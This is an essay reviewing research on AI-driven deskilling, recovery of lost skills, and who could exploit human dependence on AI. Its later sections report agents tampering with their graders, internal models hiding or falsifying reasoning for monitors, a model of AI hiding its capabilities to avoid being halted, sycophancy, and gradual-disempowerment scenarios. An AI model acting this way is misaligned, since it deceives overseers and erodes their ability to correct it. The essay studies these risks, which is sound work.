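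But AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI right afterwards, those students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged about 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they also wrote slightly better essays without help.

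The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. This probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish trial. In Turkey, the AI solved problems for the students, and the test later measured problem solving. Here it did some of the drafting, and the test measured knowledge of the topic. Students who asked AI to explain ideas kept their gains in test scores. Those who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but this advantage disappeared once they wrote alone. The students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning. The trial also lasted only a week.

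*Brainrot* describes similar differences among programmers. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 people used an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who had AI understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, yet they did not finish significantly faster. The harm was greatest among those who used the AI passively. The experiment was small and tested people soon after a single task, so it measured what they failed to learn, not whether they became worse programmers.

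The effect of AI is harder to identify when people choose whether to ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a study in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last stage, those who had asked for help correctly solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The help may have stopped people from improving, but those who were worse at the puzzles may also have been more likely to ask for it.

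Studies of longer use outside schools are rare, and their results are mixed. Trattner describes a four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues on judging whether claims are true. People did better with AI, but when they judged new claims alone right after using it, their accuracy declined from week to week. The experiment had no comparison group working without AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI helped customer-support workers learn their job.

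### Pilots and the autopilot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors or students have. Casner and colleagues tested pilots' skills in 2014. According to Trattner's summary, skills that pilots rarely practised had declined, especially thinking skills such as navigating and remembering procedures. Their ability to fly by hand held up better.

One explanation is that physical skills last longer than mental ones. Another is that pilots still practiced flying by hand for a few minutes per flight, while the computer did nearly all the navigating. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the skills differed in both type and amount of practice. However, Budzyń and colleagues' reply cites a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation had also weakened pilots' manual skills.

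The pilots are a better example of losing a skill than the students, because they had learned to navigate without the computer. Their case also suggests that whether someone has been "deskilled" is too broad a question, since a pilot can remain good at landing an aircraft while becoming worse at working out where it is.

### What makes a loss more likely?

How much of the task people hand over seems to matter most. The Turkish students who could get full answers learned less than those who got only hints, and the pilots' skills declined most where automation did most of the work. Colonoscopy AI takes over much less. It marks suspected growths, but the doctor still steers the camera, looks at the same images and decides what to remove. This may be why doctors in Japan who used it for years did not get worse.

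People also seem to keep or gain more ability when they attempt the work themselves. The best evidence is the Turkish trial, because the researchers assigned the chatbot versions at random. However, the version that gave hints also contained guidance from teachers, which may have helped too. The Chinese students who kept spending time on their homework fit the same pattern, but they may have differed in motivation from those who didn't.

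It is less certain that learning a skill well before using AI protects it. Experienced doctors mostly kept their skills while students fell behind, but these studies differ in much more than experience. A student who fails to acquire a new skill has a different problem from a doctor with 28 years of experience who loses an old one. In China, younger students lost more than older ones, which fits the idea that a good foundation helps. Yet high-achieving students lost more than low-achieving ones, which suggests that being good at a subject is not enough. Nobody appears to have taught people a skill to different levels, given them AI for months, and then tested them without it.

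People could more easily avoid a loss if they could tell it was happening. The Turkish students could not tell, but the undergraduates who had used AI in Contractor and Reyes's trial estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. This may have been easier for them because the effect was positive, as most of them expected.

### From a few months to a whole career

A short study can miss a slow loss that becomes large over a career. Suppose doctors lose 2% of their remaining ability to find adenomas each year. A doctor who starts by finding them in 28.4% of patients would find them in about 28.3% after three months, a change too small for a study the size of the Polish one to detect. After 30 years, the doctor would find them in 15.5% of patients.

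A sudden fall is also a poor guide to the long run. If the Polish doctors had kept losing 6 percentage points every three months, they would have found no adenomas after about 14 months. Their detection rate must level off or recover at some point, and three months of data cannot show where. Park, Kim and Han (2026) fitted a mathematical model of forgetting to the results for doctors, students and pilots in *The enrichment paradox*, but each case had only one measured decline, so the fit is weak evidence of what happens later.

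The longest studies of individuals, cited in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, found that people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. A follow-up three years later found the same pattern. But people with a poor sense of direction may also rely on navigation more, which could explain these results.

Most of the doctors in these studies kept practising without AI. In Poland and Japan, doctors did about half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. The Norwegian doctors each used AI for between 69 and 312 colonoscopies, a small part of a career. None of these studies covers doctors who get no unaided practice, as would happen if a hospital used AI for every patient for ten years.

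Doctors who have trained with AI from the start are only a few years into their careers. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than doctors who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Even a larger study would take decades to show how such doctors perform late in their careers, and by then they would probably be using very different AI.

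## Can people and institutions recover abilities they have lost?

People and institutions can usually recover an ability if somebody else has kept it. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars and later started again, using textbooks and teachers that were still available. The US nuclear weapons programme took about eight years to relearn how to make a secret material, because most of the people who knew how had left and the records were incomplete. A mathematical model published in 2026 predicts that abilities handed over to AI will be almost impossible to get back, but this doesn't follow from the model's equations.

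### A model of ability and delegation

Park and colleagues based their model on insect symbionts such as *Buchnera*, which they describe as shrinking from about 4,300 genes to 580 while its host supplied what it needed. The model follows two quantities. H is people's ability at a task, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of the work they delegate to AI. Ability grows with practice and decays with delegation:

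change in ability = learning − forgetting

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People practise only the work they keep (1 − D). They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no ability learn a little.

In the simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03. People's ability would settle at about 0.85 if they always delegated a fifth of their work, about 0.41 if they delegated half, and almost zero if they delegated three-quarters.

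But people also choose how much to delegate. They hand over more when AI outperforms them, and when others are doing the same:

change in delegation = pull of better AI + social pressure

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's ability on the same scale as H. (Earlier, K stood for a nutrient concentration.) D̄ is the average share that other people delegate, γ sets how strongly people respond to better AI, and δ sets how strongly they respond to each other.

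When K is below 1, the model has two stable states, which it returns to after a small disturbance, and a tipping point between them. In one state, people have full ability and delegate nothing, because they are better than the AI and practice keeps them better. In the other, they have no ability and delegate everything, because the AI always looks like the better choice.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at several values of K, with some randomness. Average ability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with K at 0.85, at 0.16 with K at 0.90, and at 0.05 with K at 0.95. The steepest fall came near 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold.

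The paper also recommends that people do 20% of their work without AI, which it says would preserve most of their ability. But in the simulations with K at 0.90, 20% practice raised final ability only from 0.16 to 0.31. People had started at about 0.8, so they still lost about 60% of their ability. Even 40% practice left them at 0.53.

AI failures helped in the same way, because they forced people to practise. Ability rose from 0.13 with a perfectly reliable AI to 0.35 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Few hospitals or airlines would accept a system that failed so often, and the model does not include the damage the failures would do. Failures in 5% of steps, which is closer to what people might tolerate, raised ability only to 0.16.

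People might use the time AI saves to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a version with two skills. Moving the freed time to the second skill modestly raised total ability while AI could do only the first, but people lost both skills once AI could do both.

### Is there a threshold at 0.85?

The threshold depends heavily on where the simulated people start. Each begins with an ability of about 0.8 and delegates about 10% of the work. Since γ and δ are both 0.5 in the simulations, such a person initially delegates more under the second equation whenever K exceeds 0.7. The paper's diagram shows that people who start with an ability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of the work keep nearly all their ability even when K is 0.95. Park and colleagues attribute the threshold to random fluctuations that push people past the tipping point. These fluctuations may contribute, but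 a population that was better trained before AI arrived would have a higher threshold.

The paper estimates K by dividing AI models' scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, already well past the threshold. But the model can't be used to predict when the losses should appear, because its steps do not correspond to any length of time.

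The evidence for the model is thin. Each rate of forgetting comes from a single measured decline:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

The formula gives 0.02 per week for the Polish doctors, whose detection rate fell by 21% in relative terms over 12 weeks. It would have fitted a decline of 5% or 50% just as exactly, so the fit does not test the model. The model also counts every decline as forgetting, although the Turkish students had only learned less. The figure for pilots equates the 38% who failed some tasks with a 38% loss of ability in the average pilot.

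In a larger test, Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds. The scores came from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation. But they used the spread of the internet in place of D. Internet use is a poor measure of how much mathematics a student delegates, and the data end before students had chatbots. Three parameters shared by all countries can't explain why Finland scores far above Indonesia, so the model presumably uses a separate starting score for each country. If so, much of the close fit may come from lasting differences between countries.

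The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. The average for developed countries fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018, then by 17 points in the next four. Park and colleagues reply that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper where internet use was higher. They accept that this does not prove cause and effect, and they describe the threshold as hypothetical and not yet observed.

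### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated an ability for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. Their equations give a much shorter time. Suppose the AI disappears and people do all the work themselves. D is then zero, only the learning term remains, and someone who starts with no ability reaches a level H after

t = [ln((H + ε) / (1 − H)) − ln ε] / (α(1 + ε))

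With the paper's settings, reaching half of full ability takes about 92 steps. The paper gives two recovery times, 77.8 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another. The second seems to come from assuming that people keep learning at their very slow initial rate, whereas in the model they learn faster as their ability returns.

Under total delegation, ability falls from 1 to 0.1 in 77 steps. Rising from zero to 0.9 takes 135 steps, so recovery takes longer than loss, but less than twice as long. After ten years of total delegation, recovering to 0.9 would take under three years if each step is a week, nine years if it is a month, and 23 years if it is a year.

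The model does make the delegation hard to reverse. People in the model have no reason to stop using the AI while it works and outperforms them, so they never begin to relearn.

Relearning starts slowly in the paper's model because it assumes that people need existing ability in order to learn. If ε were zero, someone with no ability could never gain any. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 steps to 28, and nobody has measured what it should be. The assumption is odd for a single person, since every child starts with no algebra and many learn it from someone who knows it. Park and colleagues compare the loss to Muller's ratchet, but that process operates only in lineages that cannot get working genes from outside. A person who has forgotten a skill can usually find a book or a teacher.

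### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs now play far better than any human. People still spend years learning the game, and the best players train with the programs. This contradicts the model, in which people inevitably become totally dependent on AI once it is as good as they are or better, whatever their starting point.

The model is wrong here because its second equation assumes that people delegate whatever a machine does better. Someone who lets a program choose the moves is no longer playing, and tournaments forbid it. The game is valuable because a person chooses the moves, and Rousse made a similar argument about commitments.

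Most work isn't like this. A patient wants the right diagnosis and may not mind who or what makes it. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move, is a closer parallel because its main international federation lets players consult programs, and they do. Chess shows that dependence isn't inevitable even when machines are better, but it gives little reassurance about skills that people keep up mainly because someone pays for the result.

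### The Navy and the stars

In celestial navigation, sailors work out their position by using a sextant to measure how high the sun or a star is above the horizon. The US Navy stopped teaching it after satellite positioning made it seem unnecessary. Training in the fleet ended in 2006, but sources disagree about when the Naval Academy dropped the subject. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, dates the decision to 2006, while Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) reports that students there learned it only until 1998.

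The US Navy brought back training in celestial navigation for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2015) attributed the return to the threat of cyberattacks and quoted an Academy instructor who said of relying on computers that "there's no backup". Arneson thinks ordinary faults, such as electrical failures, are more likely to cause trouble.

The recovery was partial. Academy students got three hours on celestial navigation within a broader navigation course. The sailing magazine Ocean Navigator reported that they learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. Commissioned officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School received 26 hours of teaching, including the practice with the instrument that they would need in an emergency.

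The Academy changed its mind nine years after 2006, but relearning took up little of that time. For most of those years, the Navy did not think it needed the skill. Once it did, an officer could learn the method in days. A ship that loses its satellite signal in mid-ocean can't wait that long, so it needs someone aboard who already knows the method.

The Navy could act quickly because the knowledge had survived elsewhere. A standard navigation textbook still covered celestial navigation, the crew of the Academy's racing yacht still used sextants, and many older officers had presumably learned the method before the cuts. In this respect, the Navy resembled a free-living bacterium that has lost a gene its neighbours still carry.

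### Rediscovering Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear weapons. The government made it in the 1980s for warheads including the W76, which submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

According to a 2009 report by GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and workers had since dismantled it, apart from a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

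The agency recognised the danger. It planned to build a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered developing a substitute that was easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. An earlier review of another warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

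The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The pilot plant lost its funding for a while after 2003. In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches and launched an emergency effort but did not solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
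|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready | $24 million |

This amount covers only the overrun, so it understates the cost of recovering the ability, because the agency had already planned to pay for a new plant and years of trials. The agency was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, according to an official statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That was about eight years after it had decided to start again.

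GAO blamed the trouble on an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, as well as lost knowledge. It also noted that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. But the plant's late opening would have mattered much less if the staff had still known the process.

Secrecy probably made the loss worse, because nobody outside the weapons programme could have kept a copy of the Fogbank process. Civilian sailors, by contrast, had unintentionally preserved celestial navigation for the Navy. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites an article from Los Alamos, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, reporting that the agency had lost nearly all its knowledge of the material. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now describes preserving and teaching weapons knowledge as a job in its own right, with a dedicated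 research centre.

### How institutions forget

An institution keeps an ability by passing it from one generation of staff to the next. The workers' retirement was enough for the agency to lose the ability to make Fogbank, even if they all still remembered how.

Suppose a country has 400 specialists in some kind of surgery, spread evenly over 40-year careers, so that ten retire each year. AI takes over the simpler operations, and hospitals stop training beginners. Each specialist can train one beginner at a time, training takes four years, and newly trained specialists can teach immediately.

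| Hospitals resume training after | Specialists left | Time to get back to 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 200 | 8 years |
| 30 years | 100 | 16 years |
| 36 years | 40 | Impossible from within |

After 36 years there are still 40 specialists, but all of them will retire before they can finish training anyone. Tests of individual surgeons would not have revealed this problem. The surgeons who remain are the most experienced, so the average score might even have risen while the country was losing the skill. The studies of doctors and students described earlier tested individuals, so they would miss a loss of this kind.

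The example also suggests when Park and colleagues might be right that learning requires existing ability. Somebody must have the ability, though it need not be the learner. If H measures the ability of a whole profession with no outside teachers, relearning slows as H approaches zero.

Written instructions can replace some of the teachers, but much of what skilled people know is tacit, meaning they use it without having put it into words. When the weapons agency went back to its pilot plant, it found that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of Fogbank. Experienced workers may have used such techniques without thinking to record them.

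AI might make recovery easier, because a system that can do a task can often help teach it. A capable AI holds much of the knowledge its users have given up, just as microbial helpers carry the genes their beneficiaries lack. But people can use this help only while they still have the AI, so it won't be available if they have to relearn a task because the AI failed.

### What young mathematicians expect

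AI could soon break the chain of training in mathematics. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

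These are expectations, and nobody has yet counted how many actually leave. The question also did not measure the size of the change, so a drop from 90% to 85% in someone's likelihood of staying counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. Many would have left even without AI. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that 53% leave academia at the end of a mathematics doctorate and that only 30% ever get a permanent academic post.

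Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released AI solutions to more than 700 open problems, so opinion may since have become gloomier. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, from earlier in the year, is more cheerful. Its reporter spoke to over 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and many were optimistic about AI.

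The written answers are more useful for understanding how the training could break down. One respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student needed done. AI could now do the calculation easily, but doing it gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. "Small projects matter for students to learn things," the respondent wrote, and urged colleagues to keep giving students such problems even when AI could solve them.

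Another respondent worried that universities would compare the cost of a postdoc with the cost of enough AI use for a professor, which the respondent estimated at one-twentieth as much. A university that chose the AI might get more theorems for its money that year, but it would have one fewer person who could become a professor, and it would notice the savings long before the shortage.

Some students described pressure to skip the practice. One avoided AI to learn to solve problems, but saw that students who used it had published more, which could help them get jobs. Another admitted asking AI to explain difficult arguments instead of working through them, and found it harder each time to go back to working through them alone. These are individual reports, and others in the survey said AI had helped them understand papers faster or do stronger research.

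Not everyone expected the profession to shrink. One respondent thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI. Another pointed out that people who wanted to understand mathematics had always been able to learn it despite calculators. Some people will probably keep learning mathematics for enjoyment, as they do chess. But professional mathematicians also need salaries and years of supervision, which enjoyment alone won't provide.

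In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose changing how mathematicians are trained and hired. Papers are no longer good evidence of ability when AI can produce a decent result within an hour, so they would give more weight to talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring. They want to preserve people's capacity to develop and understand mathematics, whether people or AI prove the theorems. Their plan relies on experienced mathematicians to mentor and examine students, and in 30 years those mathematicians would have to come from today's graduate students and postdocs.

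## Who could exploit human dependence on AI, and by what means?

AI companies, governments and AI systems themselves could all exploit people who depend on AI. They could demand more for the service, withdraw it or threaten to, or bias its advice in ways that people can't detect. In the best-known disputes of 2025 and 2026, customers lost access to a model but soon had at least a partial substitute, so these cases are better evidence that people are vulnerable than that they were exploited. Over a longer period, companies and governments could stop needing people's work, leaving people with less bargaining power. AI that needs people's help might evolve to benefit them, but a recent theoretical model suggests that this protection is easy to lose.

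People are exposed if losing their supplier would hurt them. The supplier exploits them if it uses that fact to get something they would otherwise refuse. A hospital that can't read scans because its AI has broken down is only exposed. If the supplier gets the hospital to pay double for the AI because none of its doctors can read scans any more, the supplier is exploiting it.

| Possible exploiter | Worse terms | Withdrawal or its threat | Bent quality or advice |
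|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Raises prices once customers have lost the skill | Closes an account or retires a model | Steers users towards products it profits from |
| Government | Makes a company hand over users' data | Bans a supplier | Makes a company slant what its AI tells people |
| AI system | Keeps some of the resources it manages for its own ends | Refuses or sabotages work | Hides mistakes or misleads its users |

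### When users cannot judge the service

The earlier calculation of how much a supplier can charge assumed that customers know what the service is worth. If they don't, the supplier can charge up to what they believe it is worth. Suppose an AI adviser is worth 10 a day and costs 8. The company then changes it to favour products that pay a commission, which cuts its value to 6. A customer who notices will leave, but one who doesn't will keep paying 8 and lose 2 a day. A more honest rival helps only if the customer can tell that its advice is better.

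Losing a skill makes skewed advice more dangerous, because people who can no longer do a task are less able to check the AI's work. Following advice is not harmful in itself, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that deferring to AI disempowers people only if it distorts their view of reality, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or affects their actions in similar ways.

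A company can distort its AI's advice without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter users too much. People noticed because the flattery was obvious, but they would have been less likely to notice a small bias in medical or financial advice.

### Two withdrawals in 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its manner or thought of it as a companion. About a day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

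Users depended on OpenAI here, and how quickly they could replace GPT-4o varied with what they wanted from it. Someone who needed help with a spreadsheet could use GPT-5 or a rival's model the same day. Someone attached to GPT-4o itself had no substitute, because OpenAI had never published the files needed to run it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have removed the model to make money, and it probably reversed the decision so quickly because subscribers could cancel. This was mostly exposure rather than exploitation, but people who had used GPT-4o for free now had to pay for it, and a company that set out to exploit their attachment would also have charged them.

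In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf makes a tool for writing software, and its customers relied heavily on Claude. News organisations had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that Anthropic was short of computing power.

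Windsurf found a partial substitute within days. It bought some access to Claude through other providers, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered a discount on a Google model. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude after another company, Cognition, bought it. Anthropic had not asked for a higher price or better terms, so this was not hold-up. Anthropic may still have gained by denying its product to a future rival. Windsurf's customers were exposed too, although they had no contract with Anthropic and many had probably never considered that the company could interrupt their work.

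### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the third case, the customer was a government with power over its supplier. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The two sides later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

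In early 2026 the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal hours later to provide models for classified networks. But a deal does not immediately provide a working replacement, and President Trump had given the department six months to phase Claude out.

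The courts have not settled the dispute. The department had used two separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had sufficient grounds to regard Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

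The department had built Claude into some of its systems, so it depended on a supplier that could refuse certain uses. Anthropic, in turn, depended on a customer that could also damage its business with other firms. The California judge's finding suggests that the designation was a punishment for refusing the department's terms, which would make it an attempt to exploit that power. It may instead have been an honest judgement that the supplier might restrict military systems, in which case the department was reducing its own exposure.

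The quick arrival of a substitute protected the department from hold-up, since Anthropic could not demand much when a rival was ready to step in. It also made Anthropic's limits easier to get around, and those limits were partly meant to protect people outside the deal. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement could allow surveillance of US citizens. Competition between suppliers protects the customer, who may not be the person the AI affects.

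A government that can threaten a company's business could also demand that the company change what its AI tells the public, and users might never learn of it. Nobody in this dispute accused the department of trying to do this with Claude.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also choose not to release its best AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

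This already happens to some extent. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it has no current plans to release the model and that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

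The stated reason for holding back a dangerous model is safety, and that may well be the right decision, but it would still change who depends on whom. Suppose a drug company using public AI needs two years to find a new treatment, and an AI company using its internal model needs two months. The drug company would have to buy the result at the AI company's price or compete at a great disadvantage. Mills describes a proposal for AI companies to offer products in fields such as science and mathematics while keeping their most capable models internal. Customers would get what the models produce but couldn't direct or examine the models.

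An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for training and for its own use of the model. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply addresses the advantage that an internal model would give its developer over everyone else.

### Could an AI system exploit its users?

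An AI system could exploit people only if it acted as though it had aims that conflicted with theirs, but it would not need to be conscious or hate anyone. Slanting its advice to serve those aims seems the easiest means, because people would have an obvious reason to replace a system that openly refused to work or kept resources for itself.

Some systems have already misled the people testing them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an OpenAI evaluation of about 1,200 AI agents in which much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system grading them. Mills's sources report that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. This is good evidence that AI can distort what its supervisors see, but it doesn't show that any AI has yet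 used people's dependence to gain something from them.

Testing may also give an AI a reason to hide what it can do. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a case where people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding its abilities is easy enough, a highly capable AI does better by appearing weaker, even if it means well. People then could not tell how much they depended on its restraint.

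Mohseni also asks how much people could demand from an AI that did not care about them. They have two kinds of leverage, the AI's need for what they supply and the harm they could do to it if cooperation broke down. Such an AI would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI only if

share of resources people need < output the AI loses without people + output people can destroy

where each quantity is a fraction of the total. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI would produce 30% less without them, it gains by letting them have that 10%. If robots later reduce its loss to 5%, and people could destroy only another 2%, the AI does better by giving them less.

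The second kind of leverage shrinks as AI grows, because damage equal to 2% of AI's output today would equal only 0.2% once it produces ten times as much. Even if the condition is met, an AI with a strong bargaining position could keep nearly all the gain and leave people with little more than their outside option, which is what they would have if cooperation ended. That could be worse than life before AI if AI systems had by then outbid people for land and energy, and worse still if people had forgotten how to do the work.

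Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. If AI remains a tool, the same reasoning applies to whoever controls it. Only those who control something that nobody else can supply have leverage. If five countries could all make the chips an AI needs, each would undercut the others and gain little, unless they acted together.

### When nobody needs people's work

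*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the reverse of human dependence on AI, in which institutions may stop needing people. Companies pay workers because they need labour. Governments have reason to listen to citizens who pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does all this, people lose leverage that they may not have realised they had.

The argument covers three parts of society:

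- **The economy.** AI replaces workers and then managers, so people earn less and make fewer of the decisions.
- **Culture.** AI produces more of what people read and watch. Ideas that harm people could spread more easily, because a society no longer needs a productive population to succeed.
- **The state.** Officials rely on AI to write and carry out the law, and a government that does not depend on its citizens' work has less reason to represent them.

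Losses in one part of society make losses in the others worse. People with less money have less political influence, for example, and can then do less to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power, and that making each AI obey its developer would not be enough to prevent it. They think the loss could become permanent and might lead to human extinction.

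In this account, people are the helpers, and the institutions that relied on them have found another supplier. Mohseni compares this to the loss of mitochondria. Nearly all complex cells keep their mitochondria because they need them, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its own after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Similarly, most working horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and organise.

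*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay by a sympathetic critic, relies on the first of these differences. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies, land and the AI systems themselves. They would receive the income, which governments could tax. The essay concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so it expects power to become concentrated in a few hands. It doubts that everyone would lose power unless AI was also misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its owners did not want. The leaders of a few governments and companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and cooperate to prevent it.

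This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose power, but most people may still be exploited by those who own the AI, if not by the AI itself. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work. If nobody needed their work, they would rely on property rights and benefits that a government could change, and that government would have less reason to fear them.

The essay also argues that people could respond to problems as they appeared, because the process would be slow, and that aligned AI could help them. It adds that handing decisions to AI might be good if AI made them better than people do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related sociological objection that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the losses but omit feedback that would slow them, such as protest, political conflict and organised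 resistance. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may react long before AI can replace them.

People are likely to resist, but the timing matters. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it is strongest before AI can do their jobs. If people lose only a little each year, they may wait too long to strike.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit in an online forum, questions whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is weaker if AI does not care about humans. Laws still protected former aristocrats because other people wanted the same protection, but AI might have no use for laws that protect human bodies or homes.

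### Does AI's need for people protect them?

Lo and Zhao ask whether evolution could make AI benefit people even if nobody designed it to. They model competing lineages, each a family of AI systems that share the same technology. A lineage consists of many instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. In every cycle of training and deployment, an instance either uses all its resources to produce more copies or spends a fraction c of them on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned.

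Aligned instances therefore produce fewer copies in normal times. If they make people richer and people then support AI in general, their selfish competitors gain just as much. Selection favours alignment only if people direct their help to the instances that helped them.

In the model, this help comes after a disaster. With probability p in each cycle, a shock such as a software failure or a loss of power hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. Let h be its own capacity to do this, divided by people's. (Several of these letters stood for other things in earlier sections.) If people give no rewards in normal times, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

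p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

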